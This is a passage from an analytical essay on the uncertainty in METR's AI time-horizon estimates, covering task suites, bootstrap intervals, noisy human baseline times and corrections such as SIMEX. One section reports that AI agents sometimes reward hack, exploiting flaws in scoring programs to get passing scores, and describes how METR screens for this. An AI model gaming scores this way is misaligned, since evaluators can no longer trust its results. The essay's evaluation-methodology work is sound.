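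The bootstrap treats every human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. The increase is small because the squares of independent errors add, so an error half as large as the existing one makes the total only about 12% larger. Errors that all point the same way don't cancel. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

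The bootstrap interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve. Most of the reasonable alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent models, so adopting one of these would move the whole interval downward, even when the new estimate stays inside the old interval.

Each interval also assumes a particular tool setup. In January 2026, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and tested five models with both on the TH1 tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of these changes are due to luck on individual attempts. On the TH1.1 tasks, METR ran three models with both programs, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either one, so this switch probably mattered little.

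Most importantly, the bootstrap interval leaves out the difference between the suite and other work. A bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite, so no resample of TH1.1 contains a 60-hour task, a project that involves negotiating with a client, or a type of programming that METR never included. The interval describes how the horizon might vary across similar suites, but not how it would change in a real company.

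METR's change of task suite is a limited test of the intervals. METR listed both TH1 and TH1.1 horizons for seven models, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The exception was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. One miss in seven could easily be chance. The test is limited because the suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised, so their horizons should agree more closely than those from two unrelated suites. METR also thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and resampling the old suite could not have reproduced that shift.

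### How METR means its error bars to be read

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, set out the limits of the measure in METR's January 2026 note, using Opus 4.5 as the example. Kwa insisted that METR means the whole interval when it publishes one. At the lower end, there is a 2.5% chance that METR would happen to draw tasks hard enough for its code to return a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" about whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

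The intervals had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and they were widening as the suite approached saturation. Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above it, although such differences often decide which model people call the leader.

The note also covers problems that an interval can't measure. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and this selection could bias the results. AI developers can also train models on tasks similar to the ones that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the developers do, which Kwa considers hard.

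Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The approach seems to fail completely on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs whose known prices should be a reasonable proxy for the hours of work involved. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success on it, and Kwa could not explain why.

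A longer horizon also may not save a proportionate amount of human work. An AI with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. The meaning of very long horizons is unclear, because METR's tasks involve no interaction with other people, whereas most jobs that last for months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone, and we can't tell which from METR's data.

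Kwa still defends the long-run growth rate. The horizons in the original paper span several orders of magnitude, so the trend would hardly change if GPT-2's horizon were three seconds instead of half a second. Tasks and baselines are so expensive that METR did only the work needed to establish this trend, and the data are too thin for some finer questions. Kwa's argument supports the six-year trend well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how capable the newest model is, or who starts a forecast from that model's horizon alone.

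### Comparing models whose intervals overlap

Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap, because METR gives them the same tasks, and a suite that happens to be easy lengthens both horizons. Readers often assume that overlap rules out a ranking, which would be reasonable if each model had taken a separate random set of tasks.

Suppose a second AI's success rate on the invented suite is 10 percentage points lower than the first's in every family. With all five families drawn once, its horizon is 4.4 hours, compared with 9.6 hours for the first AI. In the draw that favours speeding up programs, the second AI's horizon is 15 hours and the first's is 41. In the draw that favours security, they are 2.5 and 4.9 hours. The two AIs' ranges overlap heavily, but in each draw the first AI's horizon is between 2 and 2.7 times as long as the second's.

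How much this helps depends on how closely the errors in the two horizons move together. If both logarithmic horizons have an error of s and the correlation between the errors is r, the error in their difference is

s√(2(1 − r))

With separate suites, r is zero and the error in the difference is 1.41s. If r is 0.75, the error is half as large, at 0.71s. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in METR's horizons as highly correlated. One reason is that models tend to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between their results. This figure measures correlation in task success, not in horizon errors, so it can't be used directly as r, but it suggests that comparing models on the same tasks makes the error in the difference much smaller.

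To compare two models, an analyst redraws the task families and tasks once for both models, and redraws the attempts separately for each. The analyst then refits both curves, records the ratio of the two horizons, and repeats the process thousands of times. If one model has the longer horizon in more than 97.5% of the redraws, the ranking is fairly secure for tasks like these. METR's published intervals can't be used for this test because METR redraws the suite separately for each model, which removes the correlation between the two models' errors.

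A simpler method compares two models' success rates task by task, without estimating horizons. The analyst subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each task, then tests whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. Easy and hard tasks then matter only insofar as the models differ on them. Related tasks don't provide independent evidence, so the test should treat each task family as a single unit.

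METR used a task-by-task test of this kind to compare its two testing programs, Vivaria and Inspect. On the TH1 tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (interval 39 to 150). The intervals mostly overlap, but in the paired test o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, as did GPT-4o. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR warned that the published intervals overstate the variation between two sets of attempts at the same tasks, because they also account for variation in the choice of tasks.

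Pairing removes only the difficulty that two models share. If one model is better at speeding up programs and the other at finding security flaws, a redraw with more of one kind of task can still reverse their order.

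## Few long tasks and the choice of tasks

Resampling a suite can only reuse tasks that METR has already written, and few of those are long. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This mattered less when the best models had horizons of an hour or two, because many tasks in the suite were longer than that. Once horizons passed ten hours, the suite had few longer tasks left to constrain the right side of the curve.

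### How many long tasks a measurement needs

If METR wanted to determine whether an AI's horizon is 16 or 32 hours, tasks of about 24 hours would separate the two about as well as any. With a slope of 1, predicted success on such tasks is 40% if the horizon is 16 hours and 57% if it is 32. Telling these rates apart at the usual 95% level takes about 34 unrelated tasks, counting each task as one result. With a slope of 0.6, like Opus 4.6's, the rates are 44% and 54%, and telling them apart takes about 93 tasks. Distinguishing between horizons that differ by a factor of two could therefore require more long tasks than TH1.1 has.

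On May 8, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The longest task in the suite is 30 hours, less than twice that length, so at a 16-hour horizon the data end soon after the curve crosses 50%.

Long tasks are scarce partly because they take so long to time. One 16-hour baseline takes a professional two working days. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and estimated the other 26, whereas in TH1 it had measured 6 of 14. The top of the scale is therefore more exposed to errors in the estimates than it was in TH1.

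### The fourteen tasks of 2025

A year earlier, TH1 had a similar shortage of tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025, pointed out that frontier horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range where the suite had only 14 tasks. The author thought people were inferring far too much from those 14 tasks, including dates for advanced AI, research priorities and, according to anecdotes, investment decisions.

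The post's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes partly because it failed every task of two to four hours. The author counted only six such tasks, most of them capture-the-flag contests, in which a contestant breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. The author suspected, without direct evidence, that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills because they could help criminals. If so, the estimate partly reflects that decision. Whatever the reason for the failures, six tasks that are mostly of one kind are a poor sample of all work of that length.

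With so few tasks, the chart would also be easy to game. The documentation for HCAST describes the topic of every task, so a developer could write or buy training data on those topics. Most of the tasks in the critical range were security contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly set out to improve its Codex models at both. The author was concerned that horizons on METR's tasks may grow faster than on other work because the tasks overlap with developers' ordinary commercial goals, but did not accuse anyone of training for the chart.

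One or two more successes, the author argued, could lengthen a horizon considerably. A rough calculation supports this. If the slope β stays fixed and all tasks count equally, one more task solved multiplies the horizon by about

exp(1 / (β · Σ p(1 − p)))

where p is the predicted chance of success on each task and the sum runs over all the tasks. For 14 tasks spread evenly between one and four hours, a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the sum is about 3.4. One more success then lengthens the horizon by 35%, and two lengthen it by about 80%. Tasks outside this range add to the sum, so the real effect would be smaller at a fixed slope. Even half the effect would be comparable to METR's correction of its regularization mistake.

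The post also questioned the exponential trend. The trend remained when the author recalculated the horizons from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had solved and assuming one slope for all models. The author concluded that horizons add little to ordinary benchmark scores, and that a model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

Commenters mostly accepted the complaint about noise but disputed the one about the trend. One replied that the result depends on when a model solves the additional task. A straight line on METR's chart requires steady gains, which the logistic formula can't produce by itself. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and lead to the same exponential trend, and posted a deliberately crude straight-line fit to illustrate this.

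Another commenter explained why the choice of curve matters little for the trend. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the overall success rate shows roughly where a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and any symmetrical curve puts the 50% horizon near the middle of that transition. The author's reconstruction from overall scores would therefore be expected even if the measure were sound.

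Another dispute was over whether human time predicts AI success at all on tasks longer than a minute. The author suspected that the very short SWAA tasks produced most of the relationship. When a commenter repeated the analysis without them, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, similar to the 7.2 points on the full suite. But human time accounted for only 51% of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%.

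The post gives good reasons not to infer much from any one model's horizon in 2025, but an error of 35%, or even 80%, hardly affects a trend that spans several orders of magnitude.

### What happened when the tasks changed

METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how much a horizon can depend on which tasks happen to be in a suite. The estimates below, in minutes, are for the same models on both suites:

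| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The change of tasks most clearly affected the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. On TH1, the November version's horizon was 1.6 times as long as that of the March version, released eight months earlier, but on TH1.1 the two are practically equal. From TH1 to TH1.1, GPT-5's lead over the November version of GPT-4 grew from a factor of 16 to a factor of 59, while Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 1.5. If the new tasks had changed every model's horizon by the same factor, these ratios would have stayed the same.

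METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to luck in the attempts. It had no fixed rule for choosing tasks. The new ones were HCAST tasks left out of the 2025 paper that later passed METR's quality checks, so the mix depended partly on which tasks were ready. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but says the exercise showed how important it is to define the range of tasks a horizon is supposed to represent.

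METR estimated TH1.1 horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and the earliest would have needed substantial changes to their scaffolds. METR's long-run chart therefore combines TH1 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with TH1.1 figures for later models.

The 17 additional long tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval, but models with longer horizons still had wide intervals. By February 2026, the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was again more than four times the estimate.

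### Public and private tasks

An analyst can also change a suite by leaving tasks out, and the public tasks are a natural choice. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, meaning that anyone can read their instructions and solutions. They are 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, one of the 66 SWAA tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench problems. METR asks developers not to train on these tasks, but a model may have encountered them anyway, so a horizon based only on private tasks would be a reasonable alternative.

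Barry's research note for METR calculated such horizons. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. To find out why, Barry compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
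| Symbolic regression (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Chat model training (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Code-contest solver in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

Four RE-Bench problems account for nearly all of the difference. METR rates them at eight hours each, close to the task length at which Opus 4.6's curve approaches 50%, so they are very informative about its horizon. Each also appears to be the only task in its family, so it counts in full. A task from the largest family, which has 20 members, counts less than a quarter as much.

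Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The goal in these problems is to get the best possible result on some measure, such as speed or accuracy, and Anthropic also found in its own tests that the model was unusually good at that type of work. Barry concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. If the model's strength is real, its horizon depends on how much optimisation work METR puts in the suite, and there is no obviously correct amount.

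Choices like this can compound. With a fixed slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8.4 hours on all the tasks, and Barry's figures imply about 5 hours 45 minutes on the private tasks alone. Fixing the slope and excluding the public tasks are both defensible, and together they cut the published 12 hours by about half, to a value still inside the published interval. Excluding the public tasks also lowers the 80% horizon under METR's usual curve, from about 70 minutes to roughly 51.

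### Deciding which successes count

A suite's results also depend on what evaluators accept as a success. AI agents sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR calls this reward hacking, and looks for suspicious attempts by using AI models, searching for keywords and reading transcripts. Several people then examine these attempts and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model was allowed to generate enough text, since an agent that reaches the limit partway through a task would look less capable than it is.

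These decisions matter more as fewer long tasks remain. If only the 31 long tasks counted, wrongly accepting a trick that worked in every attempt at one of them would lengthen the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, by about 25%. Wrongly accepting one attempt out of six would lengthen it by about 4%. Including shorter tasks would reduce both effects. The bootstrap takes the final scores as given, so its interval doesn't include disagreement between reviewers about what counts as a success.

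For TH1.1, METR repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Such changes improve the suite, but they also mean that the tasks change in response to how AI models behave on them.

### The harder tasks of November 2026

The 27-hour horizon that METR measured on the TH2 tasks isn't directly comparable with the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, which came from TH1.1. The rise from 12 to 27 hours is 1.2 doublings, but switching from TH1 to TH1.1 alone changed GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 of a doubling. If the switch from TH1.1 to TH2 had an effect of similar size, the rise on a single set of tasks could be about 0.6 or 1.8 doublings, depending on the direction of the effect.

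Kinniment and colleagues also found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This creates a new kind of difficulty for measuring time horizons, which requires tasks that people can finish and AI can't. Such tasks are becoming hard to find in coding and optimisation.

Writing still longer tasks would be very expensive. If METR wanted ten tasks of 200 hours each, with two baselines per task, the baselines would take 4,000 hours of successful work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the 2025 paper. Ten tasks would also be far too few to estimate a horizon precisely.

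A comment under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists cheaper options that researchers are working on. AI judges calibrated against known human times could rate task difficulty, which would remove the need for baselines. Researchers could also collect human times on a larger scale, or observe AI in ordinary use. But many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours. The commenter thought METR might be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. Researchers would then have no direct measurement for checking a forecast that requires a horizon of several hundred hours.

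Adding longer tasks also doesn't address the bias toward work that a program can score. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a score for how well it did. This training is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. METR had found earlier that AI agents perform substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. Two suites with tasks of equal length could thus give quite different horizons if one required only a working program and the other required work that a colleague would accept.

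### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's suites cover a small part of the work people do for a living. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, including school mathematics contests, science questions, programming problems, computer use, self-driving and questions about videos. METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many AI models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

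Some of these estimates were rough. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, METR used OpenAI's annotations of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. For the AIME, a mathematics exam with 15 questions in 180 minutes, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and spread the rest between them. For OSWorld, where an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR divided the lengths of human demonstrations by the human success rate of 72%.

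If a benchmark had separate scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both a horizon and a slope. A single overall score can't determine both, so for benchmarks with only that, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of its original estimates and always within a factor of two.

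The shortcut works worse when a benchmark's tasks are much shorter than the horizon. Consider a benchmark where every task takes a person ten minutes:

| Overall score | Horizon with slope 1.3 | With METR's assumed slope (0.87) | With slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 1.6 hours | 5 hours | 60 hours |

The horizons differ by a factor of about 5.5 at a score of 80% and nearly 40 at 95%. A similar error affected LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Its true slope is much steeper than the assumed one, so the shortcut converted the high scores of OpenAI's o4-mini into a horizon that was far too long and made progress look too fast.

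Despite these problems, the broad differences between kinds of work are too large to be artefacts of the method:

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
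| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Calculated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR's tasks were near the middle of the intellectual group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months since 2024. This is the best support for commenters who defended the chart by citing similar trends elsewhere. None of the benchmarks showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

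The gap for computer use is a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At similar growth rates, with a doubling every four months, that is a delay of nearly two years. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. They can't explain all of it, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure. The gap for self-driving is widening because its horizon grows more slowly. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

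The method failed for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer, since a question may concern only a few moments. METR tested whether irrelevant footage explained the weak relationship between length and success by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Even the length of the relevant parts had little or no effect on success.

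Saturation can also weaken the link between task length and failure on a benchmark where it used to hold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the older GPT-4 Turbo appeared to do worse on questions that take people longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this effect only weakly. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining errors may depend on things other than length, and the curve of success against task length becomes too flat to locate a horizon. METR left out results where doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

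The nine benchmarks probably favour AI compared with human work as a whole, because benchmark tasks tend to be easy to score, which makes them easy to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that the benchmarks don't test. Computer use was the only area compared that had very short horizons, so the comparison can't show whether such areas generally catch up.

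METR did not know in 2025 whether time horizons on benchmarks differ from those on real work only by a constant factor or also grow at a different rate. Naam provides some evidence that the growth rates differ. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence, but if the difference persists, multiplying METR's horizons by a fixed factor won't give the right horizon for a research laboratory's own work. The date when AI could run such a laboratory would then depend on how fast AI improves at the skills it acquires last, which METR's tasks may not test.

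## Errors in the human times

The fits and intervals described so far treat each task's human time as exact, but METR knows most of these times only roughly, and the longest ones least well.

### How a task gets its human time

METR typically records about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. People's times on the same task are roughly log-normal, so a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. The geometric mean suits such data, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted AI success better than an ordinary average. According to METR's January 2026 note, ordinary averages would have given times about 25% longer.

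For 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, up from 12% in TH1, METR has no usable timed attempts and relies on an expert's estimate. A researcher looks at informal test runs and the times for similar tasks, and sometimes consults a specialist. Most tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times, which Cotra gave as another reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12 hours literally. METR also revises the times as it reviews its tasks. In its announcement of TH1.1, METR (2026) reported changing the human times of 26 existing tasks.

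The RE-Bench problems are an exception. Their human time is fixed at eight hours, so any error is in the pass mark, which may be too high because the baseliners could use AI tools.

### How large the errors are

In the March 2026 research note for METR, Barry measured the error in single baselines by comparing the times of different people who completed the same task. About 80% of baselines fell within a factor of 3 of the true time. To measure the error in estimates, Barry used tasks that METR had estimated first and timed later, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

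Averaging reduces the error in baselines. With the spread that Barry found, the geometric mean of three independent baselines would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true time in 80% of cases. An estimated time is a single guess, so it doesn't benefit from averaging.

The estimates may be worse than Barry's figure suggests. In a forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the baselines, for some tasks that had both. The spread in the research note implies about 70%. Both figures come from tasks that someone completed under timed conditions. Nobody can check the estimate for a 20-hour task this way until someone finishes it, and the times for such tasks may be harder to estimate.

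### What noisy times do to a success curve

Suppose an AI solves every task that takes a person less than an hour and fails every longer one. With exact human times, its success curve would drop from 100% to zero at one hour. But suppose each time comes from a single baseline with the spread that Barry measured, and the suite's task lengths are distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale. The AI would then solve some tasks labelled two hours because they really take 45 minutes, and fail some labelled half an hour because they really take 90 minutes. Its measured success rate would be 81% on tasks labelled half an hour and 19% on tasks labelled two hours.

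The 50% horizon in this example is still one hour because the errors on either side cancel out, but the 80% horizon falls from one hour to about 31 minutes. Errors in the human times therefore make an AI look less reliable than it is, even if they don't change its 50% horizon.

Overestimates and underestimates no longer balance among the longest tasks in the suite. A task labelled 24 hours might be an eight-hour task overestimated by a factor of 3, or a 72-hour task underestimated by the same factor. The first is much more likely because METR's suite contains many more tasks of around eight hours than of around 72. Barry concluded that the times for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates. A strong model that solves some of these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did, and the resulting flatter curve moves the 50% crossing to a still longer task length.

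### Two corrections for noise

Barry first tried a simple correction, lowering every human time above eight hours to eight hours. This cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and changed those of older models less. Shortening tasks would reduce the horizons even if the original times were right. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few long tasks can't fully explain their long horizons. The cap is a crude test because it shortens tasks that really take 20 hours and misses a two-hour task estimated at six.

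The other correction, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), relies on the fact that an analyst can't remove the noise from the data but can add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, using a wider spread for estimated times than for baselines, and refitted the success curves. Each level of added noise had 200 simulated datasets. Barry then fitted the relationship

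horizon with added noise = measured horizon · exp(bλ)

where λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, and b describes how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing noise, at least on paper, and gives a corrected horizon of exp(−b) times the measured one.

For Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve gave a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% below the published 12 hours. Barry repeated the exercise with other curves, and with the public tasks left out:

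| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon, all tasks | Change | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min | −26% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min | −30% |
| Logistic, fixed slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min | −3% |

The fixed-slope curve hardly changes. This is probably because noise lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon mainly by flattening its curve, and a slope shared with all the other models flattens much less.

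These corrected figures are less precise than they look. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contain, the refitted horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from unchanged to 150% longer. The correction also depends on extrapolating a trend into a region where there can be no data. Barry estimated that noise might account for about 30% of the newest models' 50% horizons, with anything from zero to 60% possible, and that 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer.

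The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it lowered the latest horizon by 36%, or about two thirds of a doubling. If the correction is right, recent growth has been somewhat slower than the chart shows.

### What happens to failed attempts

METR's method also has an error in the opposite direction, because it counts only successful attempts towards a human time. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Someone who fails a task after six hours would have needed more than six hours to complete it, but METR's average leaves this out.

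Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts because measuring how people's chance of success rises with time spent would take many more baselines per task, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the subject. METR's payment scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

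A simple calculation shows why long tasks suffer most. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Suppose everyone would eventually finish, their times have the spread that Barry measured, and METR records only those who finish within the eight hours:

| True typical time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | More than 99% | 59 minutes |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
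| 12 hours | 30% | 4.9 hours |

The 12-hour task looks less than half as long as it is, because only unusually fast people contribute to the average.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry's correction for noise is about as large but lowers them. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would give a horizon between 10 and 11 hours, close to the published 12. The two analyses used different methods, so their results can't strictly be multiplied, but the comparison is a good reason not to adopt either correction alone. Barry's note lists failed baselines among the factors it left out.

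Researchers can also use the failures to compare AI with people directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that, although METR's baseliners had poor incentives on long tasks, their success rates are a better yardstick than a fixed 50%, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this view, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But METR's baseliners, treated as if they were an AI model, have a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, which seems right, since the baseliners could earn more by giving up.

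### Which errors change the doubling time

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. On METR's logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the trend line keeps its slope.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. From one minute to 16 hours is about ten doublings. Suppose METR has the one-minute tasks right, but its 16-hour tasks really take four hours. The real distance is then only about eight doublings, and AI took just as long to cover it, so the true doubling time is 25% longer than the measured one. A measured 3.6 months would become 4.5. More generally, if the measured time is proportional to the true time raised to a power a, then

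true doubling time = a · measured doubling time

If *a* is above 1, the measured times exaggerate the differences between short and long tasks, and therefore the speed of progress, and if *a* is below 1, they understate both.

An error in the doubling time can change a forecast much more than a proportionally equal error in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, starting from the horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assuming one doubling every 218 days. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

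ErnestScribbler's reanalysis replaced METR's exact human times with uncertain ones and carried the uncertainty through to the trend. It allowed for failed attempts, averages based on few people, and tasks with only an estimated time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

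The failed attempts illustrate why the trend moves so little. Even if the weakest model's horizon rose by 28% and the strongest model's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only a fifth of a doubling, compared with the nearly eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues had earlier recalculated the trend using only the fastest baseline for each task, then only the slowest, and also found that it changed little.

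### When annotators guess the times

An error in the human times did change the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Annotators sorted each repair into one of four time bands (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours) instead of timing people. Kwa and colleagues gave each task the geometric mean of its band's limits, calculated horizons in the usual way, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

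The gap comes mainly from the weaker models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.7 |
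| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.8 |

To find out why, METR had its own baseliners attempt six of the repairs. Four were from the under-15-minute band, to which METR had assigned 3.9 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The other two were from the one-to-four-hour band and took about as long as the annotators expected, averaging 132 minutes against an assigned 120.

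The two bands are thus almost five doublings apart by the annotated times, but only two by the baseliners' times. An error of this size would make progress look about 2.5 times too fast. Correcting for it would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to roughly 170, which is longer than METR's own figure. Seven baselines on six tasks are far too few to make the 170-day estimate reliable, but they show that errors in the human times could explain the whole discrepancy.

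The annotators weren't necessarily wrong. They were asked to picture an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's baseliners started without that preparation. Getting to know unfamiliar code lengthens a five-minute repair proportionally much more than a two-hour one. The doubling time can therefore depend on whose time an evaluator measures, even if every measurement is accurate.

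The same problem affects the other benchmarks that METR's supporters cite as confirmation. In a reply to a reader of Transformer, the critic Nathan Witkin pointed out that many of the human times in these benchmarks are annotators' guesses, so similar trends across benchmarks might partly reflect similar errors. SWE-bench Verified supports this concern, but it also shows that such errors don't always produce the same trend.

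### Are the baseliners a fair standard?

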